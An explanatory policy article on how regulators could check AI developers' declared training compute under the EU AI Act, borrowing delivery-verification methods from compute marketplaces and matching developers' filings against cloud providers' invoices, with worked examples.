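# Checking declared training compute with the two-sided verification of compute marketplaces

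## Training-compute declarations and the market for rented computing power

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Legislators use it as a rough early sign of how capable a model will be, and in the European Union, developers of sufficiently large models must report it to a regulator. The regulator has few ways to check the figure. But developers often rent the chips they train on, so a second company also has records of the job. The marketplaces for rented chips already have routines for confirming that the seller delivered what the buyer paid for. With changes, those routines might be used to check what developers declare.

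Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A total in FLOP is easy to confuse with a speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is how manufacturers rate chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020 with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. In a week at that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Reaching the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips at full speed, and more in practice, because chips run well below full speed in real training.

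Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a practical measure. A developer can easily estimate it before the run begins, and it rises with the money spent, so a threshold doesn't affect small companies. It also correlates with capability, because a model's errors in predicting text fall steadily as training compute grows. The correlation is loose (some critics think too loose to regulate by), and Heim and Koessler want a threshold to serve only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. They add that an outside party, such as the owner of the chips, can check the number without learning the developer's secrets.

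### Two ways to estimate the total

A developer can work out the figure from the model or from the hardware. The first method is simplest for a dense model, meaning one that uses all of its parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on every piece of input:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments that developers split text into. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model processes the token, takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more.

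*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, applies the formula to Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, and gets 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A more detailed count, which includes the extra computation that long texts require, gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a difference of about 6%. For mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only some of their parameters, N is the number of active parameters.

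The second method starts from the chips:

C = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that the run achieves. Chips are idle for much of a run while data moves through memory or an earlier step finishes. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models between 20% and 60%. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, a cluster of that size performs about 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP a day. It would cross the European threshold on the eighteenth day and reach 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP after about 67 days.

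The hardware method relies on chips and hours, which appear on an invoice, whereas the other method relies on parameter and token counts, which developers usually keep confidential. Partly for this reason, Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method as the regulator's main tool, although an invoice doesn't show utilisation. They also recommend that developers report both estimates, since the two normally agree to within a factor of two.

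Neither formula settles which operations belong in the total. Most of them go into pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then refine the model in post-training, and some of the data for either phase may be synthetic, meaning that other models generated it. Under Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, the total includes all activities meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1%. That reason is weaker now, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of its compute budget for the R1 model on post-training. They would count all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters but leave out the generation of reusable synthetic data,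 though they concede that the recital lists it. Two honest developers could therefore declare different totals for identical work, so a regulator has to fix the definition before calling either figure false.

### What developers must declare in the European Union

Under the AI Act, a "provider" is the company that develops a model and places it on the market. In the compute trade, a provider owns or operates chips and sells time on them. From here on, "provider" has only the second meaning, and "developer" means the party that trains the model.

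Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model, one that can competently do a wide range of tasks, is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and hence to pose systemic risk, if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Its developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, and it can change the threshold by delegated act.

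Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification must include the estimated amount of compute and the method of estimation, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines, which include an annex on training compute, apply this duty from the planning stage because developers allocate chips for a large run well in advance, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports. Erben and colleagues think a developer typically knows that it will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the main run begins.

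The first figure that reaches the regulator may well be a forecast, which can turn out wrong even if nobody lied. A provider's log of chips supplied can only confirm what happened afterwards. Erben and colleagues propose that developers file again when training ends and once more when the model is final. The filing at the end of training would be the useful one to check against delivery records.

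Article 53 also covers models below the threshold. It requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give the relevant parts to the authorities on request. Annex XI, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lists what the documentation must contain, including "the computational resources used to train the model" (for example, the number of floating-point operations), training time, and known or estimated energy consumption. Some developers of open-source models are exempt from documentation duties, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says they must still submit a notification if their model poses systemic risk.

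Developers send their notifications to the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises these models, through a confidential platform named EU SEND. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give the timetable. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them, including through fines, began on 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for reasons that include giving incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request from the Commission.

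The European Union did not change these articles when it amended the Act in July 2026. The amendment gave the AI Office new powers to enter business premises, examine books and data, and take copies. These powers seem useful for checking declarations, but legislators attached them to the supervision of AI systems, such as an application that a company builds on its own model, rather than to the duties on models in Articles 51 to 53. The premises must also be in the Union, and Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

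### The United States

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to notify the US federal government of current or planned training above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. They also had to report how they protected the finished model and what their safety tests had found. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ FLOP/s had to report the clusters and their locations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. As of December 2026, Congress has bills on frontier AI before it, but none has become law.

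California and New York kept the threshold in their own laws, which apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act was signed that December. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning along with the original training run. As enacted, neither law requires developers to report how much compute a model used. The threshold determines which developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

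A compute threshold of this kind still depends on an honest count. A developer that calculates that its model used fewer than 10²⁶ operations files nothing for that model, so if the count is wrong, there is no false statement on record for anyone to test. The European duty to notify has the same gap, though Annex XI partly closes it by requiring a developer under the threshold to have a figure ready if the AI Office asks.

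### How little developers publish

The public sees almost none of these numbers. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) warn in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that most available figures are indirect estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which can be off by a factor of 30 or more. An error that large could make a model at a third of the European threshold appear to be at ten times the threshold. In the companion piece *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) adds that half of the notable models have no estimate. On her timeline of the leading models, none has a figure from its developer, and almost none from the past year has even a crude outside estimate.

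*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, found that training compute is among the subjects companies disclose least about. The average overall score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that drop may be due to changes in the index, which used new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

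One partial exception is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how the company allocates its compute. But an allocation is different from the total compute behind a named model, which is what the AI Act requires. Ritchie remarks that companies must already know their totals because they need them for regulatory reporting. The difficulty for a regulator is that the people who know the number also have a reason to misreport it.

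### Accuracy, completeness and the motive to under-declare

A declaration is accurate if the declared run used the amount of compute stated. It is complete if the developer has declared all of its large runs and all parts of each run. Suppose a developer performs 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of a training run on one company's chips and another 6 × 10²⁴ on chips it rents elsewhere, and declares only the first part. The first company can truthfully confirm every chip and hour declared, but its records would not show that the whole run took 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold.

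Erben and colleagues similarly divide the problem into under-reported compute and undeclared models. For undeclared models, the regulator lacks even a rough idea of how many declarations to expect. Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and the bounds of their intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

The suggested motive for under-declaring is to avoid the duties that come with systemic risk. This motive should be strongest a little above the threshold, where a modest understatement changes the legal result. A developer whose run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have to hide 98% of its compute to get under the European threshold, and the model's performance would probably reveal the understatement. A developer whose run took 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to hide only a quarter, which is less than the usual difference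 between the results of the two estimation methods. Developers also treat model designs and dataset sizes as trade secrets, so even an honest developer has a reason to supply as little supporting detail as the law allows.

Under its existing powers, the Commission can request both of a developer's estimates and compare them. Erben and colleagues would regard a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. They admit that the comparison cannot detect fraud. Both estimates come from the developer, who can invent a number of tokens to match an invented number of chips.

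### Who sells computing power

A regulator in this position would like evidence from someone other than the developer. When the developer rents chips, that evidence could come from the provider that sells time on them, or from a platform if one matches buyers with sellers and handles the payment. The regulator is not a party to the transaction and hears about it, if at all, from the developer.

Erben and colleagues accept that a provider's data loses much of its value as a check on declared compute when the provider and the developer are the same company, or close to it. This applies to developers that own their hardware, such as Meta, which announced in 2024 that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips, and xAI, which had 100,000 in one cluster in Memphis by July of that year. It also applies to Google, which sells cloud computing and trains its own models.

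Large cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips. They know who their customers are, and they already collect detailed data on what each customer's machines are doing, for billing and performance monitoring. A customer that uses tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for several weeks is very likely training a large model.

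A decentralised compute marketplace has no central company running it. Many independent owners rent out their chips, and shared software matches them with buyers and handles payment, often in cryptocurrency. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes three relevant features of cryptocurrency: payments are irreversible, programs can settle them by fixed rules, and people can open accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification. Much of the checking in these markets relies on programs that hold a buyer's money until the seller meets agreed conditions. The lack of identification is a problem for regulators, who may find a reliable record that someone rented a thousand chips but no indication of who it was. Allen and colleagues also caution that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised in name only, so in practice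 there may be a company that regulators can question.

Developers of the largest models do not depend on these marketplaces. According to Allen and colleagues, decentralised infrastructure has yet to see real adoption in mainstream AI, and its builders have mostly shown that it can train large models, not that it is cheaper. For checking declarations, the marketplaces are therefore of interest mainly for their methods, which somebody would have to adapt to the large clouds where most rented frontier training takes place. They could also affect whether declarations are complete, because they are another place to rent chips out of a regulator's sight. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that most AI computing power is used outside the frontier labs, and estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. It also finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster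 than the industry as a whole, so their share is rising.

The AI Act requires developers, but not compute providers, to declare training compute, and the two state laws do not require providers to report their customers' training runs either. Erben and colleagues think cloud companies could technically supply the data, but they find the Commission's legal power to demand it unclear and expect some companies to resist on grounds of client confidentiality. As a fallback, they suggest that developers voluntarily request usage data from their cloud companies and offer it as proof of compliance. This would help honest developers show that they comply, but it would do less about dishonest ones, who could decline to ask or ask only the provider whose records look right. Routinely checking developers' declarations against providers' records would require new rules on what providers report, at what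 stage of the run, and to whom.

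## How marketplaces confirm that a service was delivered

Buyers and sellers of chip time both want proof of delivery, because a buyer who pays first may receive nothing and a seller who delivers first may not be paid. Marketplaces deal with this risk by holding the payment until delivery, publishing traders' past behavior and, where software can do it, testing the goods. These routines also produce the delivery record that might interest a regulator.

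### Holding the money

In ordinary escrow, the buyer deposits the payment with a third party. The seller sees that the money is there and delivers. The buyer inspects the goods and confirms delivery, and the third party pays the seller. If the buyer complains instead, somebody has to decide who is right before the money goes to either side.

In decentralised markets, a smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, takes the place of the third party. It can hold money reliably, but it can't check whether a parcel arrived or a roofer fixed the roof. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (Schwartzbach, 2020) presents a contract for such goods and services. A buyer who received nothing opens a dispute by betting that they can convince an arbiter. The seller can either concede, which returns all of the buyer's money, or match the bet. If the seller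 matches it, the arbiter looks at the evidence from both sides. The winner recovers their bet and receives the purchase price, and the loser's bet pays the arbiter.

The size of the bet matters. Let x be the price, λ the bet and γ the probability that the arbiter decides wrongly. An honest seller facing a false complaint should fight. It wins x with probability 1 − γ and loses λ with probability γ, so fighting pays if x(1 − γ) > λγ. A seller that really did cheat should concede, and it will if xγ < λ(1 − γ). Both conditions hold when

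xγ/(1 − γ) < λ < x(1 − γ)/γ

If the price is $100 and the arbiter is wrong 20% of the time, any bet between $25 and $400 works. The range narrows as the arbiter gets worse and disappears when the arbiter is wrong half the time. So this contract still needs an arbiter who can tell, more often than not, whether the seller delivered.

If the buyer does nothing before the deadline, Schwartzbach's contract treats the goods as delivered and pays the seller. A completed sale in such a system shows that the buyer did not object, which is weaker evidence than a buyer's statement that it checked.

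### When both sides put down a deposit

*Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) describes a contract that needs no arbiter. It covers digital goods, such as files, and anything else the seller can lock with a digital key. Both sides must know the good's hash in advance. A hash is a short string that software computes from data, and it changes if the data changes.

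The seller publishes a contract with the price and the good's hash, and pays a deposit into it. The buyer pays in the price and its own deposit. The seller then sends the good, encrypted and signed, and the buyer decrypts it and checks the hash. If the buyer accepts, the contract pays the seller and returns both deposits. If the buyer complains, it must forward the seller's signed message to the contract, which computes the hash itself. If the hash is wrong, the seller forfeits its deposit and the buyer recovers all its money. If the hash is right, the seller collects the price and the buyer forfeits its deposit. The contract destroys forfeited deposits, apart from fees, so neither trader can profit from the other's penalty.

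Suppose that the price is $100, the good is worth $130 to the buyer, and each side deposits $50. Leaving aside the seller's costs, the contract's rules give these results:

| What the seller sends | What the buyer does | Seller's result | Buyer's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right good | Accepts | +$100 | +$30 |
| The right good | Complains anyway | +$100 | −$20 |
| The right good | Doesn't reply | −$50 | −$20 |
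| The wrong good | Complains, with the seller's message | −$50 | $0 |
| The wrong good | Doesn't reply | −$50 | −$150 |
| Unreadable data | Forwards it to the contract | −$50 | −$150 |

The buyer moves last, so the analysis starts with its choice. If the buyer received the right good, it earns $30 by accepting and loses $20 with any other response. If it received the wrong good, it gets its money back by complaining and loses $150 by staying silent. A seller that anticipates this expects $100 from honest delivery and a $50 loss from cheating. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari prove that honesty on both sides is the only equilibrium of their game for any deposit above zero. Larger deposits strengthen the incentive to be honest, but they tie up more money and may keep some traders out.

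The proof depends on the hash, and an hour of chip time doesn't have one. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari expect that if the buyer can't verify the goods independently, the problem becomes much harder, perhaps impossible, to solve without a trusted third party. Some older schemes handle goods of this kind by freezing both deposits until both parties confirm. *Extracting Smart Contracts Tested and Verified in Coq* (2020) contains a similar contract, in which each side deposits twice the price. Both deposits stay frozen until the buyer confirms. The buyer can then withdraw an amount equal to the price, and the seller can withdraw three times the price.

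Under these contracts, a cheated buyer can lose less by falsely confirming delivery than by refusing to confirm. Suppose the price is $100 and nothing arrives. A buyer that refuses to confirm loses the whole $200 it put in, while a buyer that confirms falsely recovers $100. Refusal is a serious threat because it also hurts the seller, but the buyer has to give up money to carry it out. The scheme with the hash has the same weakness in the last row of the table, where forwarding unreadable data costs the buyer $150 and falsely accepting it would cost only $100. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari don't include false acceptance among the buyer's moves. A deposit that discourages false complaints can therefore still reward a false confirmation, which is a drawback if the confirmation is meant to serve as evidence.

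### Ratings and the fear of retaliation

A cheated buyer can also warn others by leaving a bad rating. For years, eBay asked the buyer and seller to rate each other after every sale and published each rating immediately. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) examined about 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007 and found that the two sides were reacting to each other. Traders left feedback about 70% of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have left feedback in 49% of sales, but both did in 64%. When both ratings were bad, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who left a negative rating did so a median of 0.8 days after receiving a negative one, compared with 3 days after a positive one.

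Outright retaliation was rare, at under 1.2% of the sales that both sides rated. But buyers could anticipate it, and many seem to have kept quiet. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of eBay sales, yet two-thirds of the users in their data had a perfect record.

They tested two remedies in a laboratory with 192 students, who traded for 60 rounds in groups of one seller and three bidders. After each auction, the seller chose what quality to deliver, from 0 to 100%. Under eBay's rules, the students achieved 47% of the possible gains from trade. Hiding the ratings until both sides had decided whether to leave one increased the gains by 16%, which could have been due to chance. Letting buyers also leave a rating that sellers couldn't see or answer increased the gains by 27%, which was statistically significant.

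In spring 2007, eBay adopted the additional rating and showed sellers only the average of their scores. Some buyers used it to make complaints they wouldn't make in public. About 15% of those who gave the lowest additional rating still left a positive public one. Sellers retaliated against 0.4% of these buyers, compared with 47% of those who gave the same low rating and a negative public one.

In May 2014, the home-rental site Airbnb began an experiment in hiding reviews, described in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021). For the control group, the site published each review at once, as before. For the treatment group, it held back each review until the other side had written one or the time for reviewing had run out. The share of guests' ratings that were five stars fell from 74% to 73%, and the share of their reviews with negative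 text rose from 13% to 14%. One-star ratings from guests changed more, falling by 31% according to *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020), since guests were less likely to be retaliating against a critical host. People also responded sooner, apparently out of curiosity about the hidden review, and the chance that a host would write a review within a day of the guest's rose by 74%.

In Platform Papers' *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin writes that the team detected no effect of these changes on market outcomes, even with large samples. Fradkin and colleagues also found no reduction in adverse selection, in which bad sellers stay in business because buyers can't tell them from good ones. Sealing the two reports made them somewhat more candid, but the team did not find the efficiency result seen in the laboratory.

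Ratings also become less informative over time. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) shows that buyers' ratings of sellers became substantially more positive in five online marketplaces. An earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributes at least 35–45% of the rise in one marketplace to lower standards rather than happier customers. Raters in that marketplace were candid while their feedback was private, and inflation began once feedback became public. Holtz and Fradkin report that 80.7% of ratings on the freelance site Upwork were between 4.75 and 5 stars by 2014.

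For rented chips, a public rating is probably even weaker evidence. Few providers can supply tens of thousands of chips, and a developer that depends on one of them will hesitate to criticise it. A rating also summarises past deals, so it can't show how many chips ran in the current one.

### What stands in for a tracking number

Compute marketplaces have to test machines before and during a rental because chip time leaves nothing behind to inspect afterwards. If a chip was switched off on Tuesday, nobody can establish that on Friday unless something was measuring it on Tuesday. Parcel deliveries are easier to confirm because a courier with no interest in the sale scans the parcel on the way.

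The simplest test uses software to read the chip's model name and memory size from the operating system, but the owner controls the operating system and can change these values. False hardware descriptions became a public problem in April 2024 for io.net, a marketplace that pools chips from many owners. Some suppliers had been registering chips that they didn't have to collect rewards, and the company was introducing computational tests to exclude them. Attackers then got into the system that stored device descriptions and altered the entries. The company said that the attackers hadn't reached the chips themselves, but for a time the marketplace's list of what it had for rent was unreliable.

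A benchmark is harder to fake. The marketplace sends the machine a standard calculation and times it, and an old chip that reports the name of a new one will be too slow. Vast.ai, another marketplace for rented chips, shows buyers a benchmark score for each machine and a reliability score that falls when the machine drops offline. But a benchmark covers only the minutes in which it runs, so an owner could pass it and later give part of the machine to another customer.

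Uptime probes fill some of that gap. The marketplace contacts the machine at intervals, preferably unpredictable ones, and counts missed replies as downtime. A reply shows only that the machine is on and reachable, so a marketplace can also send test jobs to check that it is doing proper work. *Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies* (Barbaccia, Vhaduri and Dibbo, 2026) describes hidden test queries with known answers, which a network mixes into normal traffic to catch providers that aren't doing the work properly. This suits inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests, because each request is small and separate. A training run fills the chips with the buyer's own code for weeks, so a test job would have to interrupt it. The paper notes that training needs specialised checks.

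Some marketplaces leave buyers to judge quality. One is Akash, which offers the broadest range of computing among the systems that Barbaccia and colleagues compare, and leaves clients to check whether AI work is correct. The buyer puts down a deposit, the provider earns from it over time, and an unhappy buyer can stop the payments by ending the lease. A lease that ran for a month is therefore a sign that the buyer was content to keep paying.

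Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, describe a more elaborate design for inference, and an early version is running under the name BeeNet. A provider signs a quote that lists its type of hardware, the models it can run, the hours it is available and its price. The gateway, which assigns jobs, checks the quote by running tests with known answers and seeing how the machine recovers from a lost connection. Before each job, the gateway signs a description of it that includes the exact model and the price. The buyer and the provider each keep a copy, so the gateway can't secretly change the terms. When the job is done, the provider and the gateway sign a receipt for the usage and the amount due. The receipt goes into a public log that the operator can add to but can't alter unnoticed. The buyer doesn't sign the receipt, so the two-sided record is between the provider and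 the platform.

Those tests show what a provider is able to do. To keep it honest afterwards, the system withholds its pay for some days, and after each receipt is in the log, a public random number decides whether an auditor will re-run the job. A provider that fails an audit loses all the pay it is still waiting for. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

p × d × (B + E) ≥ g

where p is the chance of an audit, d is the chance that an audit detects the cheating, B is any deposit, E is the unpaid earnings and g is the gain from cheating on one job. Take a provider that does 2,000 jobs a day and waits a week for its money. It has 14,000 payments at risk, and Lin and Zhang assume that it can gain at most one payment by cheating on a job. If audits detect 90% of cheating, it is enough to audit about one job in 12,600.

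The auditor must also avoid accusing too many honest providers. If honest providers will accept losing 1% of their income to mistaken verdicts, the auditor may wrongly flag at most 0.9% of the honest jobs it examines. Withholding pay for longer doesn't help, because honest providers then lose more with each mistake.

Barbaccia and colleagues derive a similar rule for a stake, a deposit that the provider forfeits if it is caught cheating. The stake must be at least the net gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection, and larger still if the provider forfeits only part of it. A provider that gains $10 by cheating and has a 5% chance of detection would need a stake of at least $200. Both rules assume that the person checking is independent, and Lin and Zhang list among their preconditions that auditors must not collude with the providers they audit.

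### Settling a rental of 64 chips

Suppose a developer rents 64 H100 chips for 30 days at $2.50 per chip-hour. The order is 64 × 24 × 30 = 46,080 chip-hours, so the developer puts 46,080 × $2.50 = $115,200 into escrow. A benchmark on the first day confirms that the machines perform like H100s. The marketplace then probes every chip once an hour, which produces 46,080 results over the 30 days.

If 10% of the probes fail, the marketplace counts 4,608 chip-hours as undelivered, returns $11,520 to the developer and pays the provider $103,680 for the other 41,472. If the provider also forfeits $2.50 of a deposit for each undelivered hour, it ends up with $92,160. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier for Llama 3.1 405B, the delivered hours would amount to about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the European threshold.

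The refund may not cover the developer's loss. The missing ten per cent of hours could be three days when all 64 chips were off, which would delay a training run by about that long. Or every chip could have dropped out briefly and often. In most large training runs, the chips work in step, so one missing chip can stop the other 63, and the developer pays for the hours they spend waiting. Probes would record those hours as delivered.

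The two sides may also disagree about how many hours failed. If the provider's log shows that only 2% did, the refund would be $2,304 instead of $11,520. The marketplace can pay out what both accept, $103,680 to the provider and $2,304 to the developer, and hold the remaining $9,216 until an arbiter has compared the logs with the probe results. This comparison may be difficult because a crash in the developer's own software can look to the developer like a hardware failure.

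In this example, the price gives the developer and the provider opposite interests in the count of delivered hours. The developer loses $2.50 for every failed hour recorded as delivered, and the provider loses $2.50 for every delivered hour recorded as failed. Each therefore has a reason to keep its own log and to object when the other's is wrong. But a buyer has this reason only if it loses something when delivery falls short, because it needed the hours and paid for them. Otherwise, it has no reason to open a dispute. Without a dispute, no arbiter examines the logs, and the marketplace pays the provider in full and records a successful delivery.

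## The case for matching the provider's report with the developer's

Even without a dispute, a regulator can ask the buyer and the seller for separate accounts of the same rental and compare them, much as tax authorities compare the wages people declare with the wages their employers report. The fullest proposal for doing this with AI training is *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). Under it, compute providers would act as intermediaries between developers and the state, as banks do when they check customers' identities and investigate suspicious transactions. Providers would keep records of their largest customers' compute use, check them against what those customers report, and in some cases cut off customers that break the rules.

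### What providers already log

The proposal requires little new data. Heim and colleagues used the privacy policies of large and small providers, and interviews with six of them, to sort the data by whether providers hold it and whether a customer could falsify it.

| Data | Do providers hold it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Often |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
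| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, to keep the equipment healthy | Yes, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip is | Some do | Yes, probably at a cost in speed |
| The customer's code, data and model settings | No | Not applicable |

Billing data matters most for checking declarations. A customer has to order chips before using them, and the provider's systems record how long the customer uses them, in some cases to the second. The customer has almost no way to change this record, but the provider can change it because its staff run the billing system. Heim and colleagues rate only how well the data withstands tampering by customers.

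Billing data also reveals little about the model. It contains no code, training data, or parameter or token counts, which providers normally can't see either. It does show a job's size and timing, which a rival would like to know. But the provider already has that information, so the regulator would be the only new recipient, and the developer must give the regulator a compute total anyway. To limit disclosure further, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could keep the detailed records and hand over summaries on request, or report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

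### Working out what the chips were doing

Erben and colleagues apply the proposal to the AI Act. In their version, cloud companies would tell the regulator the type and magnitude of a developer's workloads, which are the jobs it runs on the companies' chips. Heim is an author of both studies, so the second is not an independent endorsement of the first.

The provider can estimate the magnitude with the hardware method, using an assumed utilisation or, if it has them, measurements of chip activity or network traffic. Erben and colleagues point out that either estimate is only an upper limit, because the customer may have spent some of the hours on other work. An upper limit doesn't help much if a regulator is worried about under-declaring. It can prove that a developer declared too much, since nobody can train with more compute than they had, but a declaration below the limit could be honest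 or false.

To narrow that down, the provider needs to know what work the chips were doing. Besides the number of chips, Heim and colleagues list several signs of a large training run as of 2024: the chips run at a fairly constant rate, exchange data with each other in regular patterns and exchange little with the internet. Software can learn to recognise such signs. In one test on data from a university computing cluster, a program reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues warn against expecting the same in a commercial data centre, where hardware and software vary more, and they think even a 5% error rate may be too high when each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer. A developer could also disguise a training run, for instance by making it less regular, but this would reduce the efficiency of a job that costs tens of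 millions of dollars.

In Erben and colleagues' voluntary version, the developer asks the cloud company for the usage data, and the company can refuse. The data would be more credible if the company sent it directly to the regulator, because the developer could not edit it or leave out inconvenient pages. If a developer offers no such data, the Commission could request the invoices under Article 91 of the AI Act, but it would still see only those the developer chose to produce.

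### A procedure for matching the two reports

Neither study sets out the filings in detail. The procedure below combines their proposals with methods that Chile's tax authority uses to check companies' sales (Pomeranz, 2015, *No Taxation without Information*).

1. Before a large training run, the developer registers it with the regulator and receives a run identifier. This can be a random string, so that providers don't learn which model it belongs to. The developer gives it to every provider it rents from, and they print it on their invoices. Chile's tax authority does something similar by stamping and numbering receipts in advance, so that a firm has to explain any that are missing.
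2. When training ends, the developer files the chip-hours it used, listed by provider, chip type and date. Each provider separately files all the hours it billed to that developer, including those without a run identifier. Otherwise, the developer could hide hours by leaving the identifier off an order.
3. Software adds up the providers' figures and subtracts the developer's. It ignores small gaps, of perhaps 2%, that could come from rounding or from refunds for broken machines.
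4. If the gap is larger, the regulator asks both sides to explain it or correct their figures. In Chile, the authority writes to the taxpayers with the largest discrepancies, about 50,000 a year, and withholds their refunds until they have resolved the matter.
5. If the answers don't account for the gap, auditors examine the contracts, the bank payments and the provider's technical logs. They also audit a random sample of the cases that matched, because two false reports can agree with each other.

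In Heim and colleagues' illustration, the developer tells the provider how it used its chips, and the provider flags anything that doesn't fit. This keeps more data out of government hands, but each provider sees only its own part of a training run split across several providers. Somebody has to add up the parts, and the regulator is the obvious candidate. Heim and colleagues also call for standardised reporting across providers for this reason.

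### A gap of 1.4 million chip-hours

Suppose a developer declares that a training run took 6.0 million chip-hours on H100s rented from three providers, but the providers' invoices add up to 7.4 million chip-hours.

| Provider | Declared by developer (million chip-hours) | Invoiced by provider (million chip-hours) | Gap (million chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0 |
| B | 1.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
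| C | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Total | 6.0 | 7.4 | 1.4 |

The invoiced hours exceed the declared hours by 23%. At 40% utilisation, the declared hours come to about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the invoiced hours to about 1.07 × 10²⁵, so whether the model is above the European threshold could depend on the missing hours. Comparing the developer's own two estimates would not have revealed the discrepancy.

The regulator can also use the comparison to decide where to look. It has no questions for provider A. When it asks about B, the developer says it spent the extra 0.7 million hours on small trial runs before the main one. The dates on B's invoices support this, so the remaining question is whether the definition of training compute includes trial runs. When the regulator asks about C, the developer says those chips were running an older model to answer users' requests. Such a service exchanges data with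 the internet all day. If C's network records instead show the chips exchanging data mainly with one another, the explanation is probably false, and the regulator has good grounds for an audit.

If the auditors conclude that C's hours were training, the total rises to 6.7 million chip-hours, or about 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is just under the threshold, so the legal result would depend on B's trial runs. A mismatch gives the regulator a specific question to pursue, though sometimes it will have an innocent explanation. The procedure also works only for providers that file, so if the developer had rented from a fourth company outside the scheme, those hours would not appear in the table.

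### The price of an hour left off the invoice

We can trust a provider's figure mainly because the provider wants to be paid. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the missing 1.4 million hours are worth $3.5 million, so B and C would each lose $1.75 million if they left the hours off their invoices. The developer wants a smaller bill, as in the rental of 64 chips, and neither side had the regulator in mind when they agreed on the number.

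The provider and developer could still hide the hours by moving the money another way. The developer might label the payment as consulting, or pay more for each of the remaining hours. In the example, the invoices would then show $18.5 million for 6.0 million hours, or $3.08 per hour instead of $2.50. A regulator that knew the market price might notice, but a contract that included technical support or a faster network could explain a difference of that size. Hiding half of a run would double the apparent price, which would be harder to explain.

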